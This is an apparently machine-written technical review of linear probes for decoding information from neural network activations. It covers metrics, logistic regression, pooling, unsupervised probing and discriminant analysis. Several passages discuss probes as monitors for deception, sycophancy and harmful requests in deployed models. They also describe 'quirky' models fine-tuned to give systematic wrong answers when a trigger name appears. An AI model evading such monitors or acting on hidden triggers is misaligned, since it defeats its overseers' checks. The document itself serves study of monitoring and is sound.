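# Decoding information from the internal activations of neural networks, with and without dependencies among units

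## What it means to decode an activation

Decoding means predicting a property of a neural network's input or computation from its activations, the numbers it produces on the way to its output. The property might be whether a sentence is in French, whether a request is harmful, or which player owns a square on a game board. The function that makes the prediction is a decoder. Researchers usually call it a probe when they train it on labelled examples without changing the network. They use probes to find where in a network a piece of information becomes readable and, increasingly, to monitor deployed language models for requests and behaviour that developers want to catch.

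### Units, activations and the residual stream

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple non-linear function to the results, and passes on a new list. Each position in such a list is a unit. An activation is the set of values that all of a layer's units take for one input, and it can be treated as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a separate activation at every token position.

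Nearly all large language models are transformers, and the vector that people most often decode from in a transformer is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's embedding (the vector with which the model first represents that token) and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer computes its output from weighted sums of the stream's entries and adds that output to the stream, where it stays unless a later layer cancels it. The stream has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but many more neurons than that write to it. A single feed-forward layer, one of the two kinds of layer in a transformer, typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about a hundred neurons per entry have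 already written to the stream.

The stream also has no natural axes. If we rotated it, and rotated every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before, so there is no reason to expect entry 512 to mean anything by itself.

### From an activation to a prediction

Take a toy layer with four units and the question whether a sentence is about sport. For one sentence the activation is (2.0, −1.0, 0.5, 3.0). Fitting the decoder has produced one weight per unit, (0.8, −0.5, 0.0, −0.4), and a constant of −0.5, the bias. The decoder multiplies each unit by its weight and adds everything up:

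$$s = -0.5 + (0.8)(2.0) + (-0.5)(-1.0) + (0.0)(0.5) + (-0.4)(3.0) = 0.4$$

The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, turns this score into a number between 0 and 1 that one can read as a probability, here 0.60. This is above the cut-off of 0.5, so the prediction is "sport". A second sentence, whose activation is (0.5, 1.0, 2.0, 1.0), has a score of −1.0 and a probability of 0.27, so the prediction is "not sport".

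This is a linear probe, and real ones differ from it mainly in size. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses the same bias, weighted sum and sigmoid as its starting point for detecting harmful prompts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) fits probes to the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each prompt, on 113 yes-or-no tasks. The probe predicts, for example, whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether a headline ran on the front page.

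### Accuracy, F1 and AUROC

Three measures of a decoder's success recur in this literature, and they can give conflicting results for the same decoder. Suppose a probe estimates the probability that each of eight sentences is about sport. The three that are about sport get 0.90, 0.60 and 0.35, and the other five get 0.70, 0.55, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. With the cut-off at 0.5, the probe correctly identifies two of the three sport sentences but also labels two other sentences "sport", so it is right on five of the eight sentences, an accuracy of 0.625. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "sport" predictions that are correct, here 2/4) and recall (the share of sport sentences that the probe identifies, here 2/3), which comes to 0.57. Unlike accuracy, F1 does not count the sentences correctly labelled as not sport.

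AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a cut-off. Kantamneni and colleagues define it as the chance that the classifier gives a positive example a higher probability than a negative one. The three positives and five negatives here form fifteen pairs. The positive sentence at 0.90 scores higher than all five negatives, the one at 0.60 scores higher than four, and the one at 0.35 scores higher than three, so AUROC is 12/15, or 0.80.

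| Decoder | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, cut-off at 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Same probe, cut-off at 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Same low score for every sentence | 0.625 | 0 | 0.50 |

The last row shows a decoder that ignores its input and always outputs "not sport". It matches the probe's accuracy because most of the sentences are not about sport. Its AUROC is at chance because it gives every sentence the same score, and AUROC counts each tied pair as half.

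### Where probing came from

Neuroscientists were decoding information from brain activity before anyone did so from transformers. Their method, called population decoding, uses the joint activity of many neurons. As *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains, the experimenter trains a classifier on patterns of brain activity recorded under known stimuli or tasks, then uses it to predict the stimulus or task from new patterns. Decoding is far easier in an artificial network because the experimenter can record every unit without noise and repeat the run at will.

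Linear decoding from artificial networks goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They attached a separate linear classifier, or probe, to each layer of an image network and blocked the probes' training signal from reaching the network, so that the probes could not change what they measured. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points of one object. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error in naming the object in a picture was 0.99 on the raw pixels, 0.94 after the first block of layers and 0.31 after the last, falling almost without interruption in between.

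Language researchers adopted the method at about the same time. Early studies decoded word morphology from a translation model, the grammatical number of a sentence's subject from a recurrent network, and the depth of the parse tree from sentence embeddings. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), probes of hidden states have since recovered syntactic trees, world knowledge, truthfulness and even the correct answers to questions that a model answered wrongly.

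### Present, accessible, used

Researchers may conclude from a probe's high score that the network "represents" the property being decoded. "Represents" can mean at least three different claims, which need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the information is present in the activation. Supporting it requires a decoder, however complicated, that beats a predictor with no access to the activation. This is also the least surprising thing a probe can show. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no layer can hold more information about the answer than the layer it was computed from. The pixels of a photograph, for example, already determine whether it shows a lion. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with the same file printed as hexadecimal code, which contains at least as much information but is useless to a person who needs to recognise the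 lion quickly. *Before the Choice* (2026) applies the argument to language models and identifies the interesting question as how a model organises information that the input has already fixed.

A stronger claim is that the information is accessible, meaning that a decoder from a stated simple class can read it out to within a stated error. The evidence is the decoder's score on examples it was not trained on. In the ResNet-50 result, for example, the error of a linear readout fell by two thirds across the layers, even though information about the object could not increase along the way. Similarly, in the basketball task, anyone who knows the sport can recognize a basketball player from the letters of "Jimmy Butler", but no weighted sum of letters can identify basketball players among athletes in general, so the network has to convert the letters into a form that a linear probe can read. Linear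 readouts get special attention because the next layer of a network begins with weighted sums. As *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out, a single neuron in that layer can pick out in one step whatever a linear probe can read.

Information can become easier to decode even if the network has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio found that, in a small digit-recognition network, layers with random, untrained weights cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

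*Representation in large language models* (2025) concludes that a probe's success is good evidence that information is present, but its failure is poor evidence that the information is absent. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, noted that researchers often took a low score to mean that the property was absent. The standard counterexample is a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello, which Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023 (described in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026). Linear probes that had to distinguish black pieces from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes that had to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's reached 99%. The activations did contain the state of the board, but they encoded it relative to the current player, which the experimenters had not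 thought to try.

The strongest claim about decoded information is that the network uses it to produce its output. A decoding score can't establish this, because an activation may contain what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information from earlier processing, which no later computation uses. Testing the claim requires changing the activation and observing the effect on the output.

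Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could read the nesting depth from the residual stream (on the harder versions of the task, its estimates correlated with the true depth at 0.67), but erasing the directions it relied on did not reduce the model's accuracy. Blocking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy by 97 percentage points. However, further interventions indicated that the same residual directions help determine where the attention goes, so it would be too strong to call depth and distance unused.

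A probe can also rely on some components that drive the model's behaviour and others that mostly do not. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) examined the components of a truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Removing the components that both the probe and the model used flipped the output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for components that only the probe used and 1% for random components.

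### Why information is spread over many units

Some neurons in image networks respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve facing left, but Elhage and colleagues report that this seems rare in large language models. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so we can't assume that each concept has its own unit.

Part of the explanation is the choice of axes. If two units each represent one concept, rotating the plane of their activations by 45 degrees makes both units respond to both concepts. No information is lost, because rotating back separates the concepts again. A representation in which each concept involves many units and each unit takes part in many concepts is called a distributed representation. The residual stream has no preferred axes, so we should expect its representations to be distributed.

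The other part is crowding. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore store more concepts than it has units, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues produced it by training a tiny network to compress five concepts into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the concepts were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing concepts this way causes interference, because a readout along one concept's direction also picks up a little of its neighbours. Rare concepts are seldom present together, so the benefit of storing more of them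 often outweighs the interference.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, which also shows how much depends on the decoder. Two concepts share a single unit whose value is the first minus the second, and each is present independently with probability *p*. A decoder that reads a positive value as the first concept and a negative value as the second goes wrong only when both are present and cancel out. The share of each concept's variance that it recovers is

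$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p},$$

or about 0.95 when *p* is 0.05. The best linear decoder recovers exactly half, however rare the concepts are. A mediocre linear score can thus coexist with information that a very slightly cleverer decoder reads almost perfectly. The gap persists at scale. For one linear map to read back every combination of *k* active concepts, the layer's width has to grow nearly with the square of *k*, while decoders that search for a sparse explanation of the activation can manage with a width roughly proportional to *k*.

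Linear probes nonetheless work well very often. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, and that the strength of a concept is how far the activation extends along its direction. The idea grew out of word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen". Lee and colleagues counted 16 papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2023 and 612 by December 2025, and they criticize how loosely most of them use it. The strong version, that *every* concept a network uses is a direction, looks false, since language models represent the days of the week on a circle, for example. The weak version, that *some* concepts are directions, has plenty of support but is close to unfalsifiable, because any counterexample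 can be counted among the concepts that aren't directions.

They suggest limiting each claim to one concept, at one layer of one model, on one set of data, and saying whether it concerns how the representation forms or whether the network uses it. This seems the right approach for anyone fitting a decoder, since the evidence varies even between similar-looking facts. The relation between a country and its capital tends to be linear, while the relation between a company and its chief executive does not, apparently because companies and their chief executives appear together less often in the training text.

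### One unit at a time, or all together

If a concept is spread over many units, a linear decoder has to weight many units, and there are two broad ways to choose the weights. An independent decoder sets each unit's weight using that unit alone. It gives a large weight to a unit whose values differ a lot between sport and non-sport sentences, and zero weight to a unit whose values don't differ. A joint decoder sets all the weights together, so each unit's weight also depends on the values of the other units. Both methods produce a weighted sum like the one in the toy example, but with different weights.

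The independent and joint decoders differ when something unrelated to the label affects several units at once. For example, one unit's activation may rise both with sport and with sentence length, while a second unit responds to length but not to sport. The independent decoder ignores the second unit. The joint decoder gives it a negative weight, which subtracts the effect of length from the first unit and leaves a cleaner signal for sport. Such cases are likely in distributed representations, because any concept unrelated to the label changes many units at once when present.

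Whether the joint decoder does better in practice depends on how strongly the units vary together (their covariance) and on whether there is enough data to estimate that covariance. A residual stream with 4,000 entries has about eight million pairs of units, but Kantamneni and colleagues trained each probe in their standard comparison on at most 1,024 prompts.

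## Collecting activations and fitting a linear probe

Fitting a linear probe takes a set of labelled texts, one run of the network over each text to record its activations, and a small optimisation that turns activations and labels into weights. The optimisation is easy, but with thousands of units and often only a thousand or so examples, many different sets of weights can separate the training texts. Whether the probe finds the intended separation depends largely on choices made before the optimisation.

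### Labels and contrasting examples

The two classes should differ in the property of interest and in as little else as possible. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, wanted to detect conversations in which a language model's answer could lead to serious harm. When they asked GPT-4o to write high-stakes and low-stakes prompts, the prompts relied too heavily on particular words, and a probe could have learned those words instead of the stakes. So they had GPT-4o invent situations, write requests for each one in varying tones, lengths and languages, and then rate the stakes of every request from 1 to 10. They discarded requests rated 4 to 7, requests that GPT-4o was unsure about, and requests that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by words such as "minor" or "trivial".

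Contrast pairs control the differences between texts more tightly. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built pairs for deception in which the assistant begins to state the same true fact in both texts, with the last five words cut off. The texts differ only in the instructions at the top, which describe the assistant as honest in one and deceptive in the other. The probe uses only the activations from the unfinished fact (7 of 56 tokens in one example), because the instructions contain the label. The words of the unfinished fact are identical in both texts, so any difference in their activations must come from the context.

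Another shortcut is to detect agreement instead of sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's false claim. In 29% of their examples labelled "not sycophantic", the assistant agrees with a user who is right, so a probe that detects only agreement will misclassify them.

The examples are then split into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set. Related examples have to stay in the same set. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) sampled five answers to each factual question and kept each question's answers in the same set. Otherwise, the probe could score well by memorizing the question, a form of leakage.

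### Choosing a layer and storing the activations

Middle layers are the usual choice. Early layers have not yet computed most abstract properties, and probes on late layers can generalise unpredictably. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, proposed taking the earliest layer $\ell$ that satisfies

$$\text{AUROC}(\ell) - 0.5 \;\geq\; 0.95\,(\text{AUROC}_{\max} - 0.5)$$

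on validation data. If the best layer reaches 0.96, for example, the rule selects the first layer that reaches 0.937.

Bajwa and Poesio chose which layer to probe by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the training data into five parts, trains a probe on four, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used for scoring. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this led to layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high stakes. They suggest that properties that depend on more of the text become readable in later layers.

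The exact layer may not matter much when the test data resemble the training data. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) chose in advance a layer at 44% of the depth of each of three models. When they later tried ten depths, the average AUROC at that layer was within 0.004 of the best. A probe can also combine layers instead of using only one. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) combines activations across tokens and then across layers, with learned weights.

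The default position for collecting activations within a text is the last token, because a language model processes text from left to right and only the last token's activation can depend on the whole text. With chat models, that token is worth checking, because chat software surrounds each message with formatting markers that are the same in every conversation. In Bajwa and Poesio's high-stakes data, these markers made up 53% of the tokens in a training row, and including them in an average would have diluted the signal.

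Storage depends mostly on how many token positions we keep. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries per token at each layer, which take up about 8 kilobytes at two bytes each. For 10,000 texts of 400 tokens, one layer takes up about 33 gigabytes if we keep every token and 82 megabytes if we keep only the last token of each text. We can record several layers in one run of the model.

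### Standardising and logistic regression

Before fitting a probe, researchers commonly standardise each unit by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They compute both values on the training set and reuse them for all later data. Standardising matters because activations have no common scale. Sadeghi and Becker found that the average variance of a unit within a class was about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. Without standardisation, the same penalty on large weights would have very different effects in the two models.

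Logistic regression then searches for the weights $w$ and bias $b$ that minimise

$$L(w,b) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2, \qquad p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x_i+b)}}$$

where $x_i$ is the activation for example $i$ and $y_i$ is its label, 1 or 0. The first term charges the probe for giving the correct label a low probability. In the toy example of the previous section, the probe gave the sport sentence a probability of 0.60, which costs −log 0.60 = 0.51. It gave the other sentence 0.27, which costs −log 0.73 = 0.31 because the correct label was "not sport". If that sentence had been about sport after all, the cost would have been 1.31.

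The second term is the L2 penalty, which grows with the squared length of the weight vector. The toy weights have a squared length of 1.05, so with λ = 0.1 the penalty adds about 0.05. Without the penalty, there is often no set of weights that minimizes the loss. When there are more units than examples, some weighted sum will almost always separate the training classes perfectly, and the loss can then keep falling as the weights grow. The penalty stops this and favors directions that separate the classes without large weights.

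Published values of λ are hard to compare because software packages differ in whether they sum or average the loss over examples. Bajwa and Poesio used 10, and Mallen and colleagues used 0.001. Tillman and Mossing found that C = 0.001 worked best for raw activations in the scikit-learn library, where C is the inverse of the penalty's strength and applies to a summed loss. With 1,000 examples, that is equivalent to λ = 1 in the formula above. It is safest to try values spanning several powers of ten and keep the one with the best validation score.

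The threshold should also be chosen using validation data. A cut-off at 0.5 makes sense only if positives are about as common in use as in training and both kinds of error are equally bad. To allow false alarms on 1% of harmless texts, the threshold can be set at the 99th percentile of their validation scores. With 500 such texts, this depends on only the five highest scores, so the estimate is rough. A false-alarm rate this low can also mean missing many positives. At 1%, the best probe of McKenzie and colleagues caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations.

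### The difference in means

A simpler way to get a direction is to average the activations of each class and subtract:

$$w = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

The difference in means gives an independent decoder, whereas logistic regression gives a joint one. The difference in means needs no optimiser or penalty, and it is less prone to fitting chance patterns in the training set because it sets each unit's weight separately. But as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out, logistic regression can find a better separation when the line between the class means is not the direction that best divides the classes. The raw score from the difference in means also has no natural zero point, so the threshold has to be set from data.

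The two methods are closer relatives than they look. With a very large λ, the weights of a logistic regression stay so small that every predicted probability is close to the overall share of positives, π. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero then gives

$$w \approx \frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{\lambda}\,(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

which is the difference in means, scaled down. The penalty therefore acts as a dial. Turning it up moves the probe from joint towards independent decoding, and choosing λ on validation data partly answers the question of how much joint structure to use.

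### Quirky models, and what came after

Researchers often want a probe to work in situations where they have no labels. Mallen and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning language models to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly when the name was "Alice". In the addition task, the models were trained to accept a sum in Bob's prompts if its first digit was one too high. They trained linear probes only on Alice's easy questions, then tested them on Bob's hard ones and scored them against the true answers. A probe will pass this test if it has found the model's knowledge of the right answer, but not if it has learned what the model is about to output.

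In the first, addition-only version of the study, difference in means did best, with an AUROC of 0.81. The model's own answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.89. Probes on middle layers tended to track the truth, but those on later layers often tracked Bob's errors instead, which is the reason for the early-layer rule above.

A later version with 12 datasets weakened the case for difference in means. It reports how much of a performance gap each probe recovers, on a scale where 0 is a probe that follows Bob's labels and 1 is a probe trained on the truth in Alice's contexts. It also tests probes on contrast pairs. These probes read the activations twice, once after appending the true answer to the question and once after appending the false one.

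| Probe | Addition | Subtraction | Language inference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Difference in means | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression, contrast pairs | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Difference in means, contrast pairs | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

The original result, that difference in means does better than logistic regression, holds on addition and subtraction but reverses on language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. On average, the two methods perform equally well at the end of the prompt, and logistic regression does slightly better on contrast pairs. The first version tested on one of the tasks that suit difference in means.

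Newer comparisons are also divided. Sadeghi and Becker tested a series of directions running from the difference in means towards linear discriminant analysis, which corrects the difference in means for how units vary together within a class. Joint decoding had a large advantage on held-out examples from the datasets used for training, which covered truthfulness and sentiment in three models. AUROC was 0.60–0.89 for the plain difference in means and 0.96–0.98 for the best corrected direction.

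Logistic regression's advantage over difference in means is less reliable on unfamiliar data. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on textbook prose and tested them on medical statements in other styles. Difference in means beat logistic regression on clinical notes, whose telegraphic shorthand differed most from the training text. The paper tentatively attributes this to logistic regression fitting the textbook style too closely. Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression did better on new kinds of data for two of their three behaviours. The best logistic probes scored 0.774 for high stakes and 0.722 for deception, while the best difference-in-means probes scored 0.737 and 0.696. For sycophancy, difference in means was ahead at 0.879.

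Those results come from a single 8-billion-parameter model, and the gaps are modest. Both probes take little compute to fit once the activations are saved, so it seems sensible to fit both and compare them on validation data that differ from the training data in the same way the eventual inputs will.

### Combining token positions

A probe that takes one activation per text doesn't use the activations at the other tokens. A probe can instead score every token, $s_t = w\cdot a_t + b$, where $a_t$ is the activation at token *t*, and pool the scores of all *T* tokens into one. The table shows the common pooling rules and the result of each for a four-token text with scores of −1, 0, 4 and 1.

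| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | $s_T$ | 1 |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t s_t$ | 1 |
| Maximum | $\max_t s_t$ | 4 |
| Maximum of rolling means, window *k* = 2 | $\max_t \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} s_{t-j}$ | 2.5 |
| Softmax weighting, β = 1 | $\sum_t \frac{e^{\beta s_t}}{\sum_u e^{\beta s_u}}\, s_t$ | 3.8 |

For a linear probe, averaging the scores is the same as scoring the average activation, so mean pooling needs only one stored vector per text. The maximum depends only on the highest-scoring token, which suits properties that one word can reveal, but a single stray token can cause a false alarm. Rolling means require a run of high scores; McKenzie and colleagues used a window of 40 tokens. Softmax weighting lies between the mean (β = 0) and the maximum (very large β).

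In all of these rules, a token's influence depends on its position or its score. An attention probe learns separately where to look and what to read there. It has a query vector *q*, which determines how much weight each token gets, and a value vector *v*, which does the scoring. With *H* such pairs, called heads, the output is

$$s = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\sum_t e^{q_h\cdot a_t}\,(v_h\cdot a_t)}{\sum_t e^{q_h\cdot a_t}}$$

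According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the attention probe with one head. The Gemini version also passes the activations through a small neural network first. Even without that step, an attention probe is not linear, because the activations determine both the attention weights and the scores.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains why to pool activations across a sequence. Each activation contains some information about the earlier tokens, but in compressed and filtered form, so the whole sequence can hold a signal that no single position retains. The paper also describes covariance pooling, in which the probe's input is a matrix of how the units vary together across the text.

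The best pooling rule seems to depend on where the relevant tokens are. In the high-stakes experiments of McKenzie and colleagues, attention, softmax and mean pooling did best and the last token did consistently poorly, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on details throughout it. Bajwa and Poesio found the same ordering for high stakes, but for sycophancy, last-token probes did best and mean pooling did worst. Their sycophantic and candid replies follow one template and differ mainly in the final word, so averaging mixes the one informative token with a dozen uninformative ones. The attention probe remained competitive, and in one example it put 38% of its weight on the word that echoed the user's claim.

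The research group EleutherAI found a similar split on a larger scale with two small Gemma models. Mean pooling beat the last token on MOSAIC, a collection of text-classification tasks such as sorting news stories and bank customers' queries. The last token beat the mean on Neurons in a Haystack, an older set of probing datasets. An attention probe with eight heads mostly beat mean pooling on MOSAIC, while a probe with one head gave mixed results. On Neurons in a Haystack, attention probes were not clearly better than the last token. An attention probe can reproduce a last-token probe by preferring late positions strongly enough, but training evidently does not guarantee that it will learn the best rule it can represent.

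EleutherAI also found that mean probes did better when trained with LBFGS, a method that uses an estimate of the loss function's curvature, than with AdamW, the standard optimiser for neural networks. The eight-head attention probe beat the AdamW-trained mean probe every time, but beat the LBFGS-trained one only most of the time. The logistic loss of a mean probe has a single minimum, which AdamW had probably not reached. McKenzie and colleagues trained all their probes with AdamW and found only a small advantage for attention over the mean, some of which may come from the optimiser. Their mean probe performed best when they had little training data.

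*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts in three models. The best, a hierarchical rule, had an average AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the last token. The average gap is small because several concepts were easy under any rule. On concepts of medium difficulty, the best rule was ahead by 0.04 to 0.11. Switching from difference in means to a related way of building the direction, representation engineering, changed the AUROC by 0.15, about ten times the average effect of pooling.

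For images, the activations belong to patches instead of tokens. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (Psomas, Christopoulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that an ordinary linear probe can understate what a model has learned if the model's training favoured local detail over a summary of the whole image. The paper's attention-based probe consistently did better than the linear one.

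### Asking the model a question first

Prompted probing tries to concentrate the relevant information at a known token, whereas pooling collects it from across the text. The experimenter adds a yes-or-no question to the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and reads the activation at the last token, just before the model would answer. A logistic regression on that activation makes the prediction, so the model doesn't have to generate an answer.

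Tillman and Mossing, both at OpenAI, tested this on GPT-4o with three kinds of data: passages that experts had labelled for harassment and violence, the model's own right and wrong answers to factual questions, and film reviews. Prompted probes were substantially more accurate than ordinary ones, especially with few training examples or when the test data differed from the training data, for example in language. Asking the model directly was a reasonable baseline that needed no labels, but probes could be much more accurate given enough training data.

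Prompted probing is more accurate but requires more computation. An ordinary probe reuses activations that the model produced anyway, whereas a prompted probe needs another pass over the text. Each category needs its own pass if the question comes before the text, but if the question comes only at the end, all the categories can share one pass over the text and differ only in the last few tokens. Tillman and Mossing recommend prompted probing when enough computation is available.

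A prompted probe's success shows that the model can work out the property when asked, and that the result is easy to read from the activations at that point. To test whether the model computes the property without being asked, an experimenter needs the unprompted activations.

### Probing without labels

All the methods so far need labels, and for some properties nobody can supply them reliably. If a model knew more than its users about some subject, for example, they could not label its statements as true or false. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed a way around this called contrast-consistent search, or CCS. For each question, the experimenter writes one version answered "yes" and one answered "no". Exactly one of the two is true, though the experimenter need not know which. CCS looks for a direction along which the two versions get probabilities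 that add up to one. After centring each set of activations on its own mean, it minimises

$$L = \big[p(x^+) + p(x^-) - 1\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

averaged over the pairs. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The second term, the confidence term, is there to rule out the useless solution of 0.5 for everything, which satisfies the first term perfectly but has a loss of 0.25.

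CCS can find features other than truth, because any feature that takes opposite values in the two halves of a pair satisfies its loss equally well. The random starting point can determine which one the search finds. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) ran CCS from 30 starting points on each of nine datasets, using Llama-2-7B. With activations from the answer token, CCS reached 99% accuracy on statements about cities every time. It averaged 71% on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, with a standard deviation of 14 points. On RTE, a similar dataset, it averaged 54%, barely better than guessing.

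Schouten and Bloem also removed each term of the loss in turn, on five datasets where CCS normally works. Accuracy was still 81–100% without the consistency term, which is supposed to be central to the method, but fell to 60–70% without the confidence term. The confidence term pushes the search towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, and in well-made contrast pairs the largest variation is often the difference between true and false. They therefore look for directions that are consistent relative to how much the activations vary along them. This turns the search into an eigenvalue problem with an exact solution, which gives about the same accuracy as CCS and does not depend on a starting point. It doesn't solve the problem of datasets whose pairs differ in several ways at once.

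On the quirky models, CCS recovered 54% of the performance gap, compared with 75% for logistic regression on contrast pairs. The figure dropped to 15% when Mallen and colleagues trained CCS on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones, even though its supposed advantage is that it can train on questions nobody can label. CCS also needs a few labelled examples to determine whether high scores mean "true" or "false", because the loss is the same either way. In its favour, when CCS probes found anything in the first version of the study, they almost always tracked the truth and not Bob's errors.

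In a follow-up, EleutherAI tried to make CCS more robust by also requiring similar scores for paraphrases and by using labels where available. Averaged over all layers, the best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648 on Bob's hard questions, compared with 0.63 for the difference in means. EleutherAI called the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful.

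## How correlations among units change the best linear decoder

If we know the means and the covariance of two classes of activations, we can calculate the best linear decoder without training. We can also calculate exactly how much signal an independent decoder loses by ignoring the correlations. The loss ranges from none to most of the signal.

### The best weights for two classes

Let $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ be the difference in means between sentences about sport and other sentences. Let $\Sigma$ be the within-class covariance, assumed to be the same in both classes. Its diagonal contains each unit's variance among sentences with the same label, and its other entries are the covariances between pairs of units.

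A decoder with weights $w$ produces scores whose class means are $w^\top\delta$ apart and whose variance within a class is $w^\top\Sigma w$. The usual measure of how well the scores separate the classes is d-prime, the distance between the class means divided by the within-class standard deviation:

$$d'^2 = \frac{(w^\top\delta)^2}{w^\top\Sigma w}$$

To maximise it, let $u = \Sigma^{1/2}w$ and $v = \Sigma^{-1/2}\delta$. The ratio becomes $(u^\top v)^2/(u^\top u)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most $v^\top v$, and it reaches that value when $u$ points along $v$. In the original terms,

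$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\delta, \qquad d'^2_{\text{joint}} = \delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

This is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936. If both classes are Gaussian, no other decoder can reach a higher AUROC, as Sadeghi and Becker point out. (If the classes have different covariances, the best decoder also needs products of units and is no longer linear.)

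For Gaussian classes of equal size, with the cut-off halfway between the class means, accuracy is $\Phi(d'/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. AUROC is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$. A d-prime of 1 therefore gives an accuracy of 69% and an AUROC of 0.76.

Geometrically, the substitution in the derivation corresponds to multiplying every activation vector by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, which statisticians call whitening. Whitening stretches and squeezes the space so that the units are uncorrelated and every direction has a variance of 1. In the whitened space, the best direction is the difference in means, and d-prime is the distance between the means.

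An independent decoder replaces $\Sigma$ with its diagonal, $D$. Each unit's weight is then its own mean difference divided by its own variance:

$$w = D^{-1}\delta, \qquad d'^2_{\text{ind}} = \frac{(\delta^\top D^{-1}\delta)^2}{\delta^\top D^{-1}\Sigma D^{-1}\delta}$$

The full $\Sigma$ remains in the denominator because the correlations affect the scores whether or not the decoder accounts for them. The plain difference in means ignores the variances as well as the correlations. It matches $D^{-1}\delta$ only when all units have the same within-class variance, which is roughly true after standardising.

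### Two units with a correlation of 0.8

Suppose a layer has two units, each with a within-class variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The first unit alone has a squared d-prime of 1 and an accuracy of 69% in every row of this table.

| Mean difference δ | Joint weights, rescaled | Joint $d'^2$ (accuracy) | Independent $d'^2$ (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.11 (70%) | 1.11 (70%) |
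| (1, 0) | (1, −0.8) | 2.78 (80%) | 1.00 (69%) |
| (1, 0.2) | (1, −0.71) | 2.00 (76%) | 0.80 (67%) |

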